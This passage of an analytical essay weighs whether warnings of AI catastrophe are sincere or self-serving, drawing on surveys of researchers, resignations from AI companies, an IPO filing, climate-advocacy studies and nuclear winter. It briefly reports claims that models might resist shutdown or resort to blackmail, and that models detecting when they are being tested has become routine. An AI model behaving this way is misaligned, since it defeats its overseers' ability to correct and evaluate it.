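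The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors. On this account, the forecaster can be honest about her 10% and still be campaigning for a licensing law that the biggest companies want.

American coal regulation is one example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups supported the requirement, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to the western mines. The rule probably cost much more than it needed to. But sulphur pollution does damage lungs and lakes, and a legislator who concluded from the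 coal companies' interest that the smoke was harmless would have been badly wrong.

Support for licensing from a company that stands to gain from it is therefore a reason to check whom the bill exempts and who will write the technical standards. In the earlier formula, regulatory capture could raise the cost of licensing, *C*, or reduce the fraction of the danger that licensing removes, *r*, but it would not change the chance of catastrophe, *p*.

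The same scrutiny should apply to Amodei's proposal of September 2026 that the industry slow down together, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. Economists normally call an agreement between rival companies to limit output a cartel. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times says the industry had asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which forbids such agreements. The editorial would prefer that companies share safety standards under White House supervision. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would help smaller rivals catch up. One that also stopped others from reaching the leaders' level would protect the leaders, but it might also be what safety required if models at that level were dangerous.

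### Whether people with nothing to sell are worried

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" in October 2026. He argues that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. Alexander is himself involved in this debate, having co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill everyone, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose conduct he cites as evidence. But readers can check most of his argument without trusting him.

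For the views of unaffiliated experts, he relies mainly on a survey by the research group AI Impacts. It covered 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some may have been imagining a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them, so this doesn't mean that half of them see a 10% chance of everyone dying.

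Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people, the median estimate was 5% when the question was about AI causing such an outcome, and 10% when it was about AI causing it because humans couldn't control the technology. Losing control is only one way the outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many of them were improvising. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

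Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But even if everyone who didn't respond thought the danger was negligible, about 6% of all those invited would still have put it at 10% or more. That is far too many people to dismiss as company executives and their friends, though it is also far from a consensus, which the Bloomberg editorial says several major reviews have failed to find. Alexander doesn't need a consensus to answer the charge that only people who profit from the warnings believe them.

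He does need a comparison between people inside and outside the companies to show that outsiders are *just as* concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides a small one. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, including academics, industry engineers and AI safety researchers. They rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. If employees were repeating a company line about danger, we would expect people in industry to be more worried than academics, but they were slightly less worried. Judging by the averages, though, only about 14 respondents were from industry and seven were safety researchers, so the difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance.

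Field was mainly interested in how much the experts knew about safety research. He asked them about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some other differences were larger. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

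Field thinks some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first few papers silly tend to stop. Similarly, people who know the most theology are more likely than average to believe in God. Ball could cite Field's result as evidence of an ideology, since the people most familiar with its vocabulary hold it most firmly. Field also gave participants short passages to read, including two about the dangers of AI, and their opinions barely changed. This counts a little against the view that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't heard the arguments, though five minutes' reading is a weak test.

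The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme on AI safety, paid for the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. That funding is a reason to check the sample and the questions, as with industry-funded research. The results are also awkward for both sides, since 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

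Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saying that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Bengio is a good example, but Hinton worked for Google for a decade before he left in 2023. A better example is the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. As Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He also said that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he may have given up less than it appears. He has since founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, which gives him a stake in the problem that he didn't have when he decided to switch.

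### What company leaders believed earlier

Alexander also replies that Amodei, Altman and Musk raised the risk before they had AI businesses. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and said governments should regulate it. Alexander isn't quite right about Musk, who had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, when he gave his warning in 2014. Musk said at the time that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology.

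These statements are strong evidence against the claim that the three men invented the danger to sell their products or keep out competitors. Amodei's case is the clearest, because in 2013 he had nothing to sell. But early belief doesn't explain why someone warns more loudly in one year than another, or why he prefers one rule to another. Business interests can influence both without changing the belief.

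Motives can also differ within a company, so some of its people may be more sincere about its warnings than others. Alexander quotes a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

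The dates don't help much against the charge of ideology. Alexander's evidence that Amodei was worried in 2013 is a 62-page record of a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people interested in AI safety. It clears Amodei of a financial motive, but it also places him in one of the small circles that critics say the fear came from. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman praised it in his 2015 post. Anyone who counts Amodei, Musk and Altman as independent judges of the danger is therefore counting some of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments several times.

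A shared origin doesn't make the belief wrong. Most biologists got their belief in natural selection from Darwin, directly or through their teachers, and millions of later observations could have shown that he was mistaken. There is much less evidence that could have shown Bostrom was mistaken, and most of it is only a few years old.

### Whether the plot would work

Alexander's remaining claim is that a plot to frighten the public for profit would be stupid. The claim has some merit. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, and a company that has warned of catastrophe for years will find it hard to say it didn't know. Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and made business difficult for everyone.

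People sometimes try bad plans, and some versions of the marketing charge describe a plan that could work. Warning customers only that a product may kill them is bad advertising. But a company that says the technology may kill people, and presents itself as the careful developer, might appeal strongly to a nervous bank choosing a supplier or a talented researcher who would feel guilty working anywhere else. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* says Amodei has centred Anthropic's brand on safety and transparency. He responded to the charge that he exaggerated the risks for business reasons by saying that some of his claims could already be verified and others would depend on the future.

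If this version of the charge were right, Anthropic's employees would praise the company's precautions. Many do, but not all. Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, which is hard to explain as marketing.

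In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, and voice their fears in private. If the warnings were only marketing, we would expect these people to express more fear in public than in private. This is one man's account of his former colleagues, so other former employees would need to confirm it.

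### Resignations

Coxon's departure cost him more money than most. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Mills explains that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. If he had only wanted to speak out, he could have waited two months and owned some of his shares first. Researchers who left other companies over safety after years of work had presumably already secured theirs.

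He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could profit if alarming talk raises the value of AI companies, but the slowdown he wants would probably cost him money. His announcement also had more than 115 million views, and fame can help a campaigner a lot. He could hardly have counted on that attention, since most people who resign in protest get very little.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't cancel anyone's shares, so he may have lost nothing. But he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal still shows how much he was willing to lose.

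Both men almost certainly mean what they say. But nobody doubted that Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker, meant it in 2011 when he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements telling New Yorkers that the world would end that May. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, much higher than most worried researchers do, and his sacrifice doesn't help us tell whether he or they are right.

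To judge whether a warning is accurate, the listener has to look at what the people who resigned observed. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so. He also said that models detecting when they are being tested had become a daily part of working with them. That observation is relevant to the danger, and researchers who have never worked for an AI company can check it.

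Ball gives insiders less credit than this, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That may be true of their opinions about consciousness or the future of civilisation. But they have seen evidence of how unreleased models behave that Ball hasn't. It makes sense to ask them what they have observed and to find other people to help interpret it.

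### A stock-market filing

Anthropic's warnings now also appear in a legal document. On 26 October 2026 the company published its S-1, the form a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail.

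The law pushes companies to disclose too much, so a warning in a filing isn't necessarily an admission, even though companies can get into serious trouble for lying to investors. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the filing left out an important risk, whereas a company that lists a danger that never arrives usually loses little. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic's warnings about blackmail appear alongside the possibility of being sued, and investors can't tell from the filing whether the company thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20% or one in a million.

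The length of the list may be slightly more informative. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Both companies faced the same disclosure rules, so something else must explain the difference, which could be real concern at Anthropic, more cautious lawyers or a different mix of business. The filing also includes a letter from the founders, who say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. That letter is there to sell shares, so it is a more likely place to find marketing than the list of risks.

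Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, so the warnings didn't frighten investors away. The price doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors either, because Anthropic's revenue had also grown more than tenfold in a year.

The listing gives Anthropic stronger reasons to play down the danger. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It needs to keep selling more powerful models to pay for them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise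 on AI safety after record IPO*. Outside shareholders can't easily force him to break that promise, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But Anthropic still has to pay for its commitments. Delaying a profitable model for several months because of a test result would be better evidence of sincerity than anything in the filing.

### Who gains from reassurance

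People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while he worked at the White House. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. Baker manages a technology investment fund, and one of his complaints about Amodei was that public hostility was bad for business. According to Alexander, LeCun now runs his own $3 billion AI company. If Ball is right that working in the industry makes people less reliable, his rule applies equally to LeCun's reassurances and Hubinger's warnings.

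Chip makers lose sales if governments restrict exports or AI companies slow down. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Yet Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC were among the companies that bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. They profit if Anthropic grows and when it spends the money on chips, so it is in Nvidia's interest for Anthropic to succeed and for nobody to act on its warnings.

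Rivalry among AI companies can also influence who supports this charge. When Sacks made it against Anthropic in 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys" and mentioned that his firm had invested in it. Musk, whose own AI company was missing from Hoffman's list of responsible developers, endorsed Sacks. Musk has warned about extinction for longer than almost any other executive, so he evidently doesn't think the danger is made up, and his support for Sacks is better evidence about his relations with his competitors than about the risk.

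People on both sides also have smaller financial interests. Véliz was discussing her new book about prediction when she called some warnings marketing, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are selling a book about how AI will kill everyone. O'Connell discloses that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors. These sums probably did not determine anyone's opinion.

The sums in politics are much larger. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in promised funding. The committee supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its main backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who had asked Hedley how they could win. Meta set up committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want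 stronger safeguards.

A listener who distrusts Anthropic's forecasts because the company spent $20 million should be at least as wary of reassurance from people who spent five times as much on the other side. He should also look for people who gave something up to offer reassurance. If a researcher at a safety charity resigned because she came to think the danger was slight, and lost her salary and many of her friends, she would deserve as much credit for sincerity as Coxon, and her reasons would need the same checking.

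## How audiences respond to unwelcome policies and to scientists who advocate

The listener doubted the forecast because he dreaded licensing, and trusted the forecaster less because she campaigned for it. Researchers have studied both reactions, mostly by asking people about climate change. Their experiments show how people respond, which can be very different from how they should.

### Doubting a problem because of its solution

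Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem more when its proposed solution is unwelcome. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested it in four studies to explain why Republicans in the United States are more sceptical about climate science than Democrats. Republicans might be less afraid of a warmer world, or they might dislike the solutions people usually propose.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats all read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a policy for dealing with the problem. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others read about a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology.

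According to *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, a Duke University press release about the research, 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least the amount given in the statement, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave much the same answers whichever policy they read about.

Bangor Daily News (2014) gives different figures, 17% and 64%, for the shares of Republicans who agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One pair of figures seems to measure how much warming people expected, and the other whether they agreed with the panel. Someone can broadly agree with the panel and still expect a smaller rise than the one in the statement.

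Both gaps are large, but the experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If 60 Republicans took part in this one, 30 in each group, the 22% would be about seven people and the 55% about 16. With groups that small, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 10 to 56 percentage points. The researchers said larger samples would give a clearer picture.

These figures also compare one policy with another, so they don't show whether regulation made Republicans more sceptical or green technology made them less so. If green technology raised their estimates, they made the same mistake in reverse, since the appeal of a remedy isn't evidence for or against warming.

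Most Democrats already accepted climate science, so their views had little room to shift, and neither policy threatened anything they cared about. The lack of any effect among them therefore doesn't show that they reason better. Campbell and Kay then tested an issue on which liberals might dislike the solution, violent home break-ins. When the proposed solution was looser gun laws instead of tighter ones, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

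Another study asked only Republicans about air pollution. According to Bangor Daily News, those with unusually strong free-market views were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the remedy fitted those views. Since everyone in the study belonged to the same party, party loyalty can't fully explain the result.

Solution aversion would make opinion polls harder to interpret. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed more firmly in climate change were more likely to support a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Belief may lead to support, but Van Boven and colleagues point out that opposition to the policies could also reduce belief. If a poll finds that people who oppose AI regulation also think AI is safe, we can't tell from the poll which opinion came first.

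### Whether the doubters were biased

Campbell and Kay think the doubt was motivated, meaning that people reasoned towards the conclusion they wanted. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence for such reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people trying to reach the truth but disagreeing about whom to trust.

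They imagine a sceptic who reads a scientific report on climate change and a news article calling climate change a hoax, then dismisses the report and accepts the article. He may be protecting his opinion, or he may already have distrusted scientists and trusted that newspaper. His opinion afterwards would be the same in either case, so we can't work out his motive from it.

The same idea could explain the gap among Republicans. Suppose a Republican starts with a 30% credence that the 3.2-degree forecast is right. If he thinks the scientists are neutral, he might consider their statement four times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, which raises his credence to about 63%. If the carbon tax makes him suspect that they are campaigning for higher taxes, he might put the ratio at only 1.2, which raises his credence to about 34%. He would be discounting the scientists' statement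 as the earlier calculation discounted the licensing advocate's, and he might never have considered whether he liked the tax.

This explanation works only if he treats the policy as a clue about the scientists, even though everyone read the same scientific statement. He could be doing so, since Druckman and McGrath note that when findings are closely linked to regulation, people may come to think that scientists are pursuing a policy instead of the truth. But if an unrelated politician had proposed the tax, the proposal would not be evidence about the scientists' motives, and lowering his estimate would mistakenly treat a policy's costs as evidence about the climate.

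*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common kinds of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same scientific method to everyone but tell some people that it produced a politically welcome result and others an unwelcome one. People may reject the unwelcome result because it conflicts with what they already believed about the facts. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment partly avoids this problem because it varied the remedy but not the scientific claim.

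Participants may also have answered to express opposition to a policy rather than to report what they believed. Someone who hates carbon taxes might give a low figure for warming while privately expecting the full 3.2 degrees. Druckman and McGrath call this motivated responding. A survey can't easily distinguish it from real doubt, but the person's behaviour might reveal the difference. For example, refusing to buy a house near a rising sea would suggest that he does expect warming.

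Researchers can test whether motives matter by trying to change them. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Bolsen and colleagues gave people information about an American energy law and told some of them that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. People generally supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. But when the researchers told participants that they would have to justify their position, the endorsements had no effect. This suggests that at least some people had been following their party and could stop when they had a reason to think harder. However, the experiment measured support for a law, not belief in a danger.

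The two explanations also suggest different ways to persuade a sceptic. If he dislikes the solution, showing him another may help. Druckman and McGrath cite a finding by Kahan and colleagues that people with free-market views gave more credit to evidence of climate change after reading about geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming. If the sceptic distrusts the scientists, he may need to hear the evidence from someone he trusts.

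### When scientists call for action

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they think the public will trust them less for it. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 29% of scientists said they engaged in advocacy and 58% were willing to.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this question on 1,235 Americans. Each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from one that reported a finding to one that supported a particular policy. According to *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017), the scientist lost no credibility when he called for a "strong effort" against climate change or, more specifically, for limits on emissions from coal power stations. He lost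 credibility only when he backed building more nuclear power stations.

The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned scientists against taking them as permission to campaign for anything except nuclear power, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). He said scientists still had to consider the repercussions of what they said for their audience, their colleagues and themselves.

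Cologna and colleagues (2021), as summarised by van Sebille and colleagues, found that about 70% of Germans and 74% of Americans surveyed thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who did so was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest.

Van Sebille and colleagues ran an experiment in January 2025 with 996 Dutch adults. Each participant read one of two versions of a short article about the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants, supposedly by a professor called Ben van Weel. He only explained the effects in the neutral version, while in the other he also gave his opinions, told readers to get rid of their tiles, and said he had removed his own.

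The researchers had predicted that the two professors would seem equally credible. Readers rated the campaigning one higher, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 such experiments, but it was tiny. The experiment also compared two kinds of picture, which made four versions of the article, and the average ratings for all four were between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale.

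Readers mainly found the campaigner more sensitive. They didn't rate him significantly higher for expertise or trustworthiness, and they felt no more inclined to change their gardens. His article was more personal and informal than the neutral one, so readers may have liked the style as much as the advocacy.

### When scientists reveal their politics

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found much larger losses. They first examined the Twitter posts of nearly 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44% of the academics had expressed a political opinion on at least one of five divisive subjects, including abortion and immigration, compared with 7% of other American users.

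They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists, with political posts based on real tweets. These are the average differences from a politically neutral scientist:

| The scientist's posts | Perceived credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
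| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main results. These are averages, and responses differed sharply by party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. They trusted strongly Republican ones somewhat less, and Democratic-leaning ones less still.

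The researchers also tested 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists only 5% less. The 5% difference could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal. Journalists decide which experts the public hears from, so their preferences could affect readers who never see a scientist's posts.

A journal can lose trust in the same way. Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, and in an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted Nature much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

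### Why the results differ

A scientist who recommends fewer garden tiles reveals one opinion on a subject he is expert in, whereas posting in support of a party reveals which side he is on in many disputes unrelated to his research. People who dislike that side may then suspect everything he says.

Alabrese and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a further experiment about economists. Some economists tweeted only about research on politically sensitive subjects, while others also signalled which party they supported. Democrats found economists more credible when their research suited Democratic views, and even more so when they also signalled left-leaning politics. Republicans found economists less credible when their research didn't suit Republican views, particularly if the economists also seemed left-leaning. So a party signal strengthens the reaction, but research alone can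 reduce trust in a scientist somewhat if the audience dislikes its implications.

Audiences' responses also depend on how controversial the policy is. In *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, participants read an article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist gave only information, suggested a law to warn the public, or suggested a law to regulate and mandate solutions. Van Sebille and colleagues cite this study and Kotcher's as evidence that advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility only if the policy is very specific or highly controversial. Kotcher's results suggest that controversy matters more than specificity, because limits on coal power stations are also fairly specific.

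Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, and van Sebille and colleagues accept that a more divisive subject might have produced a different result. They still found a small difference between audiences. People who were less concerned about climate change rated the campaigning professor relatively lower than the neutral one, while those who were more concerned rated the campaigning professor relatively higher.

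The average effect of advocacy therefore depends on who is listening. Suppose a campaigning scientist's credibility rises by 5% among people who like her policy and falls by 20% among people who don't. If 80% of the audience like it, the average effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, and researchers might report that advocacy does no harm. If only half like it, her credibility falls by 7.5% on average. If the opponents are the legislators who will decide whether to pass her bill, an average that includes her supporters would be a poor guide to her credibility with those legislators.

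The studies also measured different things. Kotcher and van Sebille asked whether the scientist seemed expert, competent and intelligent; trustworthy, honest and sincere; and concerned about other people. None of these questions measures impartiality. Cologna asked about objectivity and found that it fell. Van Sebille's readers were also more likely to say that the campaigning professor's article mostly gave his own opinion, although they rated him slightly more credible overall. Scientists can therefore score higher on credibility while people trust them less to report evidence against their own position.

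### Perceived and deserved credibility

All these experiments measure how credible people think a speaker is. Ben van Weel is fictional, so nobody could have checked whether his enthusiasm for plants had distorted his judgement. Kotcher's results show that Americans can still trust a climate scientist who calls for strong action, but they don't show whether the scientist deserves that trust.

Audiences can easily find an advocate more credible than they should. If they learn that a forecaster cares deeply about protecting humanity, they may admire her and believe her 10% more readily. But caring about people doesn't make someone good at estimating risks, and in the earlier calculation an advocate's warning deserved far less weight than a neutral expert's.

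People can also trust a speaker too little. A strongly Republican chemist may know as much chemistry as a neutral one, and his views on immigration would rarely affect what he reports about a reaction. They might matter more if he were an economist studying immigrants' wages. We can't tell from the average penalty of 39% whether people made this distinction. Alabrese and colleagues found that a scientist's field had no significant effect on credibility in their main experiment, but that doesn't show whether the political penalty varied by field.

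The scientist who lost credibility by backing nuclear power is a harder case. Environmental groups have often opposed nuclear power, so a climate scientist's support for it might show that he doesn't simply follow the movement, which would be a reason to trust him more. But knowing a lot about the atmosphere doesn't make him an expert on the cost of reactors, so people may have been right to doubt his advice about them. Neither point is a good reason to doubt his measurements of carbon dioxide.

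Van Sebille and colleagues also describe a finding by Attari and colleagues that people considered a climate scientist much less credible if her own carbon footprint was high. Her flights don't change how fast the planet is warming, though they may be weak evidence of how worried she is. People might react similarly to the head of an AI company who warns about AI while building it.

Rabinovich and colleagues found that people could lose trust in scientists who wrote persuasively when they had been expected to inform, but not when the scientists were open about their aims. Openness may therefore help scientists both keep trust and deserve it. A forecaster who says at the start that she supports licensing lets her audience take that into account, and she may lose less trust than if they found out later.

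Even a perfectly accurate credibility rating wouldn't measure how far a warning should change our minds. A forecaster might score 5 out of 7 for credibility even if she was only slightly more likely to give her warning in a dangerous world than in a safe one. To measure an audience's discount properly, researchers would have to record people's estimates of a danger before and after they heard the forecaster, then compare the change with that produced by a neutral speaker.

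### From climate to AI

No published experiment seems to have had an AI researcher, company head or campaigner give the same estimate of catastrophic risk with and without calling for a policy. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, varied the subject of the news people read, not who gave the warning. Any conclusion about how advocacy affects trust in AI forecasters therefore rests on research about climate and about science in general.

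Polls about AI risk don't fill this gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Both polls took their wording from a statement that leading scientists and company heads had signed, so comparing them can't show whether the signatories made it more or less convincing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures have increased public interest in AI risks. That may be because such warnings don't work, or because nobody has measured their effect well.

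*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists, but that their opinions of AI scientists depended less on politics. An AI researcher who campaigns may therefore start with less trust than a climate scientist but face a less divided audience. This could change quickly. The survey appeared in June 2025, before investors and AI companies began putting large sums into American elections to influence AI policy. If voters come to associate worry about AI with one party, the experiments on partisan scientists will become a better guide to how audiences respond than the experiment on Dutch gardens.

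For now, the forecaster's campaign is closer to issue advocacy, so the climate studies give her some reason to think she can support a policy without losing most people's trust. They are less encouraging about licensing, which is more controversial than requiring companies to report accidents. If solution aversion works for AI as it seems to for climate change, people who strongly oppose government control of software would also be less likely to believe her 10% estimate if she paired it with a demand for licences. They might accept the figure more readily if she proposed making companies buy insurance against the damage their models might cause.

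An experiment could test whether people who dislike licensing discount a forecast of AI risk because they reject the policy or because they distrust a forecaster who campaigns for it. Researchers could give three groups the same 10% forecast. The first group would read only the forecast. The second would also read that parliament was considering licences and that the forecaster opposed them. The third would read the forecast and be told that she was campaigning for licences. If people who dislike licensing gave lower estimates of the danger in the second group than in the first, distrust of her motives would be an unlikely explanation, because she would share their view of the policy. If only the third group's estimates were lower, distrust of the campaigner would be the more likely explanation, and the researchers could then ask whether that distrust was greater than she deserved.

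## Forecast records and ways to separate forecasting from advocacy

A listener can't see whether a forecaster's politics produced her estimate, but he can compare her past predictions with what happened. He should also ask what each success or failure tested, as the history of nuclear winter illustrates.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in Science that became known as TTAPS, after their initials. They calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war could block most sunlight and cool the land to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan, an astronomer famous from television, had announced the result in Parade magazine almost two months earlier. That winter he argued in Foreign Affairs for cutting nuclear arsenals below the level at which a war might cause such cooling, which he put very roughly at 500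 to 2,000 warheads.

The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who later described the "double ethical bind", reported that a three-dimensional model produced much less cooling. The same year the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in Nature about a lack of scientific integrity in the field.

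In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across South Asia. Iraqi forces lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf, but most of it stayed in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

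His failure was a good reason to trust his judgement about smoke less, but a weaker reason to reject the theory. Hundreds of separate wells produce weaker plumes than a burning city, so the smoke might well have stayed low even if the theory was right. Suppose the smoke had a 50% chance of staying low if the theory was right and an 80% chance if it was wrong. Someone who had thought the theory 50% likely should then have lowered that to about 38%.

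In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war fought with the remaining US and Russian arsenals. They assumed the war would produce 150 million tonnes of smoke, and in the simulation average global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C and stayed low for years. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Sagan had wrongly expected smoke from the Kuwait oil fires to rise in this way.

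Researchers still dispute the amount of smoke. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group thought. Robock campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons and Los Alamos designs them, so a suspicious reader could dismiss either. But they disagree about how much of a city would burn and how high the soot would rise, and other researchers can investigate both questions without knowing anyone's motives. Someone who dismissed nuclear winter in 1991 because Sagan was a campaigner who had been wrong about Kuwait would have been far too confident.

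### Grading AI 2027

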